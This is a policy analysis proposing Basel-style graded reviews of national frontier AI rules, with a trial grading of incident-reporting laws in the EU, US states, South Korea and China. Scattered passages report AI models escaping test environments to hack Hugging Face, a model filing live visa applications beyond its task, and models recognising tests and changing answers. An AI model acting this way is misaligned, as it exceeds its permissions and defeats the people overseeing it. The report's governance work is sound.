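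The paper proposes that companies send structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialists who could respond. It also proposes that regulators use three measures to decide how strict a company's safeguards must be: the computing power at risk, the hours spent on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and a score for how robust its alignment is. The faster a company scaled up its models, the stronger its safeguards would have to be, much as a bank with more risk-weighted assets needs more capital.

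The proposal's measures could make it easier to review national rules, though it doesn't include such a review. Suppose governments agreed on a minimum of 2,000 hours of red-teaming for a certain class of model, and one country's law required only 1,200. Assessors could report a shortfall of 800 hours, or 40%, which they couldn't do if the standard were only a vague duty to test. The number could still mislead, because an hour of careless testing counts as much as an hour of skilled testing. An alignment score would be even harder to standardise, given that banks with decades of default data still disagreed about the risk of identical loans.

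Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more prominent proposal in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that the United States is well placed to take the first step towards a better way of testing models. He suggests an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under a federal agency's supervision.

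Under this plan, the body would set capability benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if it judged one necessary.

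FINRA regulates firms in the United States and doesn't grade other countries' securities laws. Hassabis's body would likewise test models, and the proposal includes no review of national rules. It wouldn't need such a review for the American market, since a Chinese or French model would face the same tests as an American one, however weak the rules in its home country. This is an advantage over the Basel method, which depends on each government to enact and enforce the standard. But the body would have no power over a developer that stayed out of the United States.

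Hassabis hopes that the American body will be a starting point for shared international standards. If other countries then set up their own bodies, each government would want to know whether the others' tests were as strict as its own, and peer review could help. But Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first, so they could change four times during a twelve-month assessment. Governments could handle this by agreeing on a stable duty, for example that no company may release a frontier model unless it has passed the current tests. Assessors would check national laws for that duty and leave the content of the tests to technical experts.

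The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, want something broadly similar. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three favour independent testing before release and a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous systems. All three also want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. The Basel Committee's members, by contrast, agree standards by consensus. A government that did not help write a standard has not promised to follow it, so a poor grade would have little influence there.

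An international body could instead check governments, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Its auditors would still need an agreed text.

### How long agreement took in banking

Banking regulators founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank's failure caused losses abroad, but took until 1988 to agree on a standard minimum capital ratio. American officials pushed for the agreement partly because they thought Japanese banks were winning business by holding less capital.

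Governments could hardly wait 14 years for a frontier AI standard, since large language models have existed for less time than that. They would probably agree on one sooner if they left the most disputed subjects for later, including what makes a model safe enough to release. A duty to report serious incidents to the authorities would be a more promising starting point. The G7 code already contains a weak version of this duty, and the United States and China have agreed to open a channel for the same purpose.

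## A trial assessment of national rules on reporting AI incidents

In a trial of the Basel method that tests national rules against a single duty to report serious AI incidents, the European Union would be largely compliant, the United States and China partially non-compliant, and South Korea non-compliant. The duty was invented for this exercise, and none of these governments has agreed to it.

An incident from July 2026 makes a good test case. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

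### The invented standard

The trial standard has four components:

1. **Developers.** It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whatever their revenue.
2. **Incidents.** The developer must report if its model, in testing or in use, kills or seriously injures someone, seriously damages property or critical infrastructure, or breaks into another organisation's computers.
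3. **Deadline.** The report is due within seven days of the developer having good reason to suspect an incident.
4. **Enforcement.** The report goes to a public authority, under a binding rule with penalties for every developer covered.

The cut-off date is 5 December 2026.

Some of these choices are arbitrary. The standard's seven-day deadline falls between New York's three days and California's 15. If the standard allowed 15 days and covered only incidents that injure people, California would do much better. A real committee would have to debate these choices, and its decisions would settle many of the grades before the assessments began.

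### What the laws require

| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | AI Basic Act | Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents |
| Developers covered | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | All network operators |
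| Reportable incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much the same as California | None specified | Harm to networks or data above a set size |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None | 4 hours for most companies |
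| Recipient | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None | Provincial cyberspace authority |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None for failing to report | Fines under other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law |
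| Binding by the Basel tests? | Act yes, code no | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it lacks this duty | Yes |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Developers who sign the code of practice promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

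SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report harm from stolen model weights, the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. They must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists major property damage as a trigger, but the statute's clause on loss of control doesn't mention it. Assessors would have to work from the statute, because even careful summaries differ on points that affect the grade.

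New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act doesn't apply until January 2027, but it counts in this trial because the Basel handbook allows a transition of up to six months for rules that a country has finalised by the cut-off date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York deliberately moved closer to California's rules, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power. This trial leaves out Illinois, which has adopted a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

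South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the science ministry the results of their risk management. It doesn't require them to report each incident by a deadline.

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. They require anyone who runs a network, including every large AI company, to report incidents above a threshold, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. The measures don't mention frontier models, but the Basel method puts substance over form, so a general cybersecurity rule can count if it produces the same duty. Separate rules from 2023 make providers of generative AI report illegal content, which is different from reporting incidents.

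The United Kingdom would be easy to assess. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Without a reporting duty, the country would be non-compliant.

### Federal action in the United States

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by the cut-off date, though several proposals would. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called another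 proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but considered it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

The White House has tried to get reports without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a White House task force responded by saying developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies then published practices for handling incidents, but these are voluntary.

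The White House demand would not count as binding under the Basel tests. Few developers would want to displease the White House, but no law backs the demand, so a court could not enforce it.

A federal rule could also take the place of the states' reporting rules without overriding them. New York's new office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk, and SB 53 has a similar provision. If Michael's process became official guidance and both states accepted it, developers could satisfy both by following one procedure.

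### The deviations

| Jurisdiction | Deviation from the trial standard | Quantifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Act has no fixed deadline | No |
| European Union | The code allows 10 or 15 days for some incidents | Yes, 3 or 8 days too long |
| European Union | A break-in that causes no serious harm may not count | No |
| European Union | The Act may not cover models still in testing | No |
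| California | 15-day deadline | Yes, 8 days too long |
| New York | The clock starts only when the developer decides that an incident has occurred | Only case by case |
| California and New York | A break-in that injures nobody usually doesn't count | No |
| California and New York | No reporting penalty for developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Yes, as a share of developers |
| South Korea | No duty to report incidents | No figure needed |
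| China | Only harm to networks and data counts | No |

The start of the clock can matter more than the number of days. Under a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's 72 hours run from the developer's determination that a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose a developer sees suspicious activity on 1 March and confirms the incident on 20 March:

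| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| Trial standard, seven days from suspicion | 8 March |
| California, if the suspicion counts as discovery | 16 March |
| New York | 23 March |

In this example, the report comes last under New York's law, even though that law has the shortest deadline on paper. Assessors who compared only the deadlines would have listed New York's rule as stricter than the standard.

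Assessors can easily calculate the share of developers facing penalties if they have a list of developers, their training runs and their revenue. If 20 developers had passed the computing threshold and eight of them earned too little to count as large, 40% would have a duty to report but face no fine under these laws for ignoring it. The actual share facing no fine may be small today, but it could well grow within the Basel method's three-year horizon as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies cross the threshold.

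Definitions are harder to quantify, but assessors could borrow the Basel Committee's idea of giving different banks the same hypothetical portfolio. They could write 20 short incident descriptions and ask each authority which ones its law makes reportable. If an authority picked five, its law would cover 25% of the cases. The result would depend on who wrote the cases, so governments would have to agree on the set beforehand.

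Real incidents would make better test cases. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But assessors would have trouble finding out how many incident reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law (bill text published by Sidley).

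### Proposed grades

| Component | European Union | United States (state laws) | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Largely compliant | Compliant | Non-compliant | Compliant |
| Incidents | Largely compliant | Partially non-compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |
| Deadline | Partially non-compliant | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Compliant |
| Enforcement | Compliant | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Compliant |
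| **Overall** | **Largely compliant** | **Partially non-compliant** | **Non-compliant** | **Partially non-compliant** |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the standard's, so it covers more developers. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. It's debatable whether that excludes an unreleased frontier model in its final tests, so the EU doesn't get the top grade for the first component. On the second, the EU falls less far short of the standard because a break-in that exposed personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights law. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but that alone doesn't prove that the law required it to.

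The United States gets its worst component grade for the definition of an incident. California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap is significant because the law doesn't cover the best-known incident of the year. A stricter team could call it severe, but the third grade seems fairer because the state laws still cover deaths and catastrophes.

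The one-notch rule would allow the United States an overall grade of largely compliant. The lower grade is more accurate, because the deadline and the penalties do not apply to an incident that falls outside the definition.

China's measures have a similar problem. If a Chinese model broke into another company's network, the victim would probably have to report it, but the measures don't make clear whether the model's developer would too. A death caused by a model's advice would not count as a cybersecurity incident.

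South Korea received this grade because it lacks the reporting duty. The grade is harsh for a country that already regulates the largest models, and a single amendment to the Act could raise all four component grades.

### State laws without a federal rule

Basel assessors grade the United States as a whole, using federal banking rules. For AI incident reporting, they would have to decide whether the laws of two states can substitute for a national law.

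The case for counting state laws is practical. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in that state, and a leading developer would find it hard to stay out of both states. If substance matters more than form, a duty that reaches nearly every American frontier developer should get most of the credit, whoever enacted it.

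The state laws are less certain to last, since Congress has several drafts that would override them. That counts against them under the Basel criterion of permanence, but assessors also have to ignore changes that are only planned. The trial follows the second rule and counts the laws. A real handbook would have to specify which rule takes precedence.

Responsibility for the result would also be split. The federal government would sign any international agreement and receive the grade, but only California can amend SB 53, and it would have no seat on the committee. California has been moving quickly by the standards of lawmaking. The governor asked on 18 September for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition, and two months later the state published recommendations that included wider incident reporting. These are still proposals, and even if California wanted to change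 the law, it would probably miss the cut-off date on the Basel timetable.

### A voluntary code beside a binding law

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act lets developers rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their legal duties. Developers get a formal presumption of conformity only by following official European technical standards. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

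Under the Basel criteria, the duty to report gets full credit because it is in the Act, but the deadline does not, because fixed time limits appear only in the code. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025, and for companies that haven't signed, the only legal deadline is "without undue delay".

The Commission might treat the code's deadlines as the benchmark for every company and fine a non-signatory that took a month to report an incident. If it did this consistently and the courts agreed, assessors would have good reason to raise the grade. In December 2026 the Commission had held its fining powers for only four months, too short to establish a practice. The EU could also settle the matter by writing the deadlines into binding rules.

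### A strict deadline beside a narrow definition

Suppose 20 serious incidents happen in a year. One country's rules require reports within 72 hours but cover only two of the incidents, while another's allow 15 days and cover 18. The second country's authority would know far more about what is going wrong. But if assessors graded deadlines and coverage separately and averaged the grades, the two countries could get the same overall grade.

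The Basel method partly avoids this because it doesn't average component grades. Assessors would still have to recognise that the definition limits what the deadline can achieve. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. This description is fair for incidents that no statute clearly covers, though it is surprising for a year in which SB 53 and the AI Act were both in force.

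OpenAI has proposed a wider definition to California, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face hack, but probably not the visa applications, since anyone can open a public form. The trial standard has the same weakness, because the model hadn't broken into anything. Making every unintended action reportable would solve this, but it could overwhelm the authority with trivial reports.

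The laws' reporting deadlines start only once a developer has discovered or identified an incident, so they don't help if the developer doesn't know about it. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents had been escaping their limits for months before they hacked Hugging Face. The trial standard has nearly the same weakness, since a company that doesn't monitor its models has no reason to suspect an incident. The standard would also need to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, a duty OpenAI has asked California to add to SB 53.

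## The case for graded reviews of frontier AI rules, premise by premise

Grading a few jurisdictions on paper is much easier than getting governments to run such reviews and act on the results. The case for trying rests on five premises:

1. Reviewers can weigh differences between national rules by the risk they create.
2. Officials from other governments can judge those rules competently and candidly.
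3. Reviews can keep pace with the technology.
4. Governments will share what reviewers need.
5. A published grade moves governments to change their rules.

If all five premises hold, and governments have agreed on a standard, graded reviews would lead them to put it into law more faithfully. This argument is a reconstruction, and objections and replies without a named author are this report's own analysis. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest published proposal, in which an international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, against minimum AI safety standards.

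If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. But a premise can hold in part. For example, even if grades never got a parliament to act, reviews could still get regulators to fix drafting errors, as they did in banking.

### Weighing differences without a capital ratio

Basel assessors can measure the effects of a weak mortgage rule and a weak derivatives rule in the same unit, points of capital ratio. AI rules have no such unit, so nobody can say whether a reporting deadline that is eight days too long creates more risk than a missing duty to protect model weights, let alone add the two risks together.

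Reviewers can still sort rules into rough categories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, placed 24 countries in tiers on 22 indicators. It found, for instance, that six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents. It also cautions against treating the results as a ranking. That makes sense because, without a common unit, there is no obvious way to combine a country's 22 tiers into one overall grade.

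A single grade could be badly misleading here. Suppose a reporting law covers 90% of developers and 90% of serious incidents, but enforcement is so weak that developers report only 10% of what the law covers. The three figures average 63%, but the authority would learn of roughly 8% of incidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), assuming the gaps are unrelated.

For a duty like this, grading by the weakest component is more accurate than averaging. Basel's one-notch rule partly does this. A stricter version would set the overall grade at the worst component grade. In the trial assessment, that would have lowered the European Union to partially non-compliant, the same grade as the United States and China.

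The drawback is that three quite different sets of rules would share a grade, and a government with one failing component would get no credit for improving the others. A good law also shouldn't fail because of a badly designed reporting form. The stricter rule makes sense only for components the duty can't work without, and reviewers would need to publish the component grades as well.

Averages can also mislead when reviewers compare countries. Suppose ten countries have one leading developer each, and under strict rules each developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is then about 1%. If one country is lax and its developer's risk rises to 1%, the total nearly doubles to about 1.9%, even though the other nine countries comply.

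These numbers are invented, but the worry is realistic. Trager and colleagues point out that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating it, so many more people could use a stolen model than could create one. A model that leaks from a country with lax oversight could cause harm anywhere.

The best reply is that reviewers could name each jurisdiction where a leading developer escapes the duty, instead of averaging countries. A lax country with no such developer would matter little today, but the Basel question about the next three years would still apply, since a company might move there.

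### Who could do the reviewing

Reviewing written rules mostly requires people who can read foreign law, but also some who understand models. Suppose the standard tells developers to test a model while it can use tools such as a web browser, and a national rule just says "test". A lawyer might call the difference minor, but an evaluator would know that a model can do much more with tools than without them.

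Few governments employ many evaluators. The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, still without China, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Membership reveals little about capacity. A personal essay on veda.ng (2026) collected these figures in August:

| Body | Reported staff or budget |
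|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff across six units, one of them for AI safety |
| Japan's AI safety institute | About 23 staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No public headcount; about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year |

Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference study (nine at most) had stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits. Laws can make this capacity look greater than it is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 23 provisions that create things like safety institutes and testing toolkits without imposing a duty on anyone.

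Well-staffed evaluators have trouble too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that frontier models already exceed their government evaluators' expertise on some tasks. It adds that models can recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy and change their answers.

This objection is serious against international testing of models but much weaker against reviews of laws. Assessors would compare a national rule with an agreed text, without having to test a model. The teams can also be small. A Basel team on risk-weighted assets usually has seven people, and the ten network members could supply that many. Lending one person would take up about 4% of the staff at Japan's institute.

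Candour is harder to secure, because almost every qualified assessor works for a government that would itself be under review. Staff at the American centre would also be in an awkward position if they had to assess European law, because the centre's tasks, according to veda.ng, include fighting "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. The Basel practice of treating stricter rules as compliant would help, since an American assessor couldn't mark the EU down for being too strict, but assessors could still be lenient towards allies.

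Peers have given poor grades to both the EU and China in financial reviews, so candour among officials is possible. There is also some evidence of cooperation on AI between Chinese and Western experts. Zeng Yi of Beijing's AI safety institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University jointly led the World Internet Conference study. But its contributors did not speak for their governments, and no American government body was among them.

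### Keeping up with new models

A Basel assessment takes about twelve months, and the current timetable gives each jurisdiction one assessment per standard by mid-2030. Developers release frontier models far more often. According to veda.ng, American government evaluators published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. That is three models in about three months from China alone. At one model a month, developers would release a dozen new models during a Basel assessment and about sixty during a five-year cycle.

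The comparison overstates the problem, because a review of national rules doesn't have to cover every model. For example, a duty to report break-ins within seven days applies to next year's models as well as this year's. Laws change more slowly than models, though California was already considering amendments to SB 53 in the law's first year.

The standard itself can go out of date without anyone changing it. Suppose it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms let a developer get the same capabilities with a tenth of the computing power, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations now takes 2 × 10²⁵ and is no longer covered. A national law that copied the threshold would still deserve the top grade. More frequent reviews would not help, since each one would compare the law with the same outdated threshold.

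Trager and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust computing thresholds over time. Existing standards bodies would struggle to do this. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the main international organisations for technical standards typically revise a standard every five years, although their committees can start sooner. Governments could make updates easier by putting only the duty in the statute and keeping the thresholds in regulations, which an agency can amend.

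The Basel Committee already has some tools for faster reviews. Its method allows assessments of a single provision, and a country that improves its rules can ask for a new grade without waiting for the next round. The secretariat then checks the changes and recommends a revised grade, which the Committee must approve.

A targeted review would suit AI well. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, one team could have asked every government whether its law required the developer to report such an incident. The answers might have been ready within weeks. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposed organisations, describes a similar idea from Kemp and others, who suggested a scientific panel on AI that would publish a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between.

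A government that has loosened its rules has no reason to request a new grade, so each grade could lapse after a year unless the government declared that its rules were unchanged or reviewers had examined the changes. As in the Basel system, a country with no final rules by the agreed date would automatically get the lowest grade.

Reviewers could also shorten the assessment itself, since preparing, commenting on and approving a review of a single duty would take less time. But governments make most of their corrections between the first findings and the cut-off date, so shortening that period would sacrifice the clearest benefit of the reviews.

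### Secrets and rivals

Bank examiners see confidential information, but it rarely matters to national security. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that examinations by FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but an examination of a frontier AI company could. Trager and colleagues worry that international inspectors would learn about algorithms, data techniques and training settings, and that hackers could steal whatever the inspectors stored.

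Their solution is to have each country's own regulator supervise companies, while the international organisation checks whether the country has suitable rules and can enforce them. A review of published law requires even less. The trial assessment drew on statutes and regulations that anyone can read, and the World Internet Conference study used only public information.

Some facts that reviewers might want would remain secret, such as how many developers had crossed a threshold or how many incidents they had reported. The Basel Committee's assessors sign a confidentiality agreement with the jurisdiction they review, but the United States is unlikely to give Chinese officials such data on those terms. Hypothetical cases could replace some of this data, because a government can explain how its law would treat an imaginary incident without disclosing a real one.

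Secret law is a bigger problem, because a government could exempt certain models from a reporting duty through a classified order, and reviewers who saw only the statute would give it full credit. They could list any national security exemption they knew of as a deviation of unknown size, but they couldn't find one whose existence was secret. A standard limited to civilian AI would avoid part of this difficulty. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal in this way, partly because they expect military agreements to take longer.

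Rivalry may keep governments from joining a graded review at all. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty and argues that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. A graded review probably would too, given how much one lax country could matter.

The Basel system offers some encouragement, since China and the United States both belong to it and have let foreign officials grade their rules. Officials from each country presumably had a say in approving the other's grade, China's in 2013 and the United States' in 2014.

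This is limited evidence, because bank capital rules have little military value and both countries would suffer in a global banking crisis. Russia's missing assessments also show how easily the reviews stop when relations collapse. Trager and colleagues think the permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on much less in AI than in aviation or nuclear power, but they see some common interests, such as preventing global catastrophes and stopping small groups from using AI to threaten major states.

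A duty to report incidents would require relatively little of the rivals. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* similarly suggests incident response and recovery plans as a topic for a group that includes both the United States and China. Each country would learn whether the other had a working reporting duty without seeing any reports.

### Whether anyone would act on the grade

In banking, poor published grades did little to change rules that legislators cared about. This objection is especially damaging for AI because the EU and the United States, which responded least to Basel grades, are among the jurisdictions whose AI rules matter most. American legislators under pressure from AI companies would have no obvious reason to take an AI grade more seriously than a Basel grade.

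A grade would have more influence if it had consequences. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Certification could also require a country to adopt these restrictions. Governments would then punish violators by default, without having to find the political will to act. In support, Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

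A ban on products built on a country's AI could work well against a small country. It might not work against the United States, since a government that imposed one would seriously damage its own economy. Trager and colleagues accept that if one key country left the agreement, others could follow in turn, weakening the agreement or ending it.

Heavy penalties would also undermine the reviews. If rating an impact "limited" or "significant" decided whether a country's companies could sell abroad, the country would contest every finding, its officials would volunteer less information, and assessors from friendly governments would face pressure to choose the milder rating.

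Rewarding good grades might do less damage. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has testing bodies review one another and bars countries from repeating one another's tests. For AI, governments could accept safety tests from any country with a good grade, so a developer would have to pass them only once. Companies that usually lobby against regulation would then have a reason to want their home country to comply. Reviewers would have to judge the quality of a country's tests as well as its law, which few governments could do now.

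### The design choices that follow

These objections rule out a direct copy of the Basel programme. They favour something narrower and faster:

| Choice | Design that best meets the objections | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Published civilian law on one duty, starting with incident reporting | Nobody checks what laboratories do |
| Scale | Four grades per component; the overall grade equals the worst essential component | Very different countries can share a grade |
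| Reviewers | One team for all countries, combining lawyers and model evaluators | Most evaluators work for governments under review |
| Frequency | A yearly comparison, targeted reviews after major incidents, and grades that lapse | Constant work for small institutes |
| Consequence | Publicity first, recognition of test results later | Little pressure on the largest countries |

A few reviewers could come from countries without frontier developers. Those countries have no leading companies to protect and would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so their reviewers would have less reason to excuse a weak rule. These reviewers would probably depend on colleagues for technical advice, which is a reason to mix the team rather than draw it entirely from such countries.

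The choice of members involves a trade-off between speed and legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* expects a group of like-minded countries to write standards quickly but with little legitimacy elsewhere, and a global group to write them more slowly but with wider legitimacy. It rates a group that adds China to the like-minded countries as medium on both.

Starting without China would be easier, and the existing network of evaluators could begin almost at once. But a poor grade would then have little influence in Beijing. Governments could avoid this by negotiating the duty with China from the beginning, even if the first reviews covered only countries that were ready.

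Consequences for a poor grade should probably be introduced last. Reviewers need a few rounds to find out whether different teams would give the same law the same grade, and until they know, a government would have good reason to object to losing market access over its grade.
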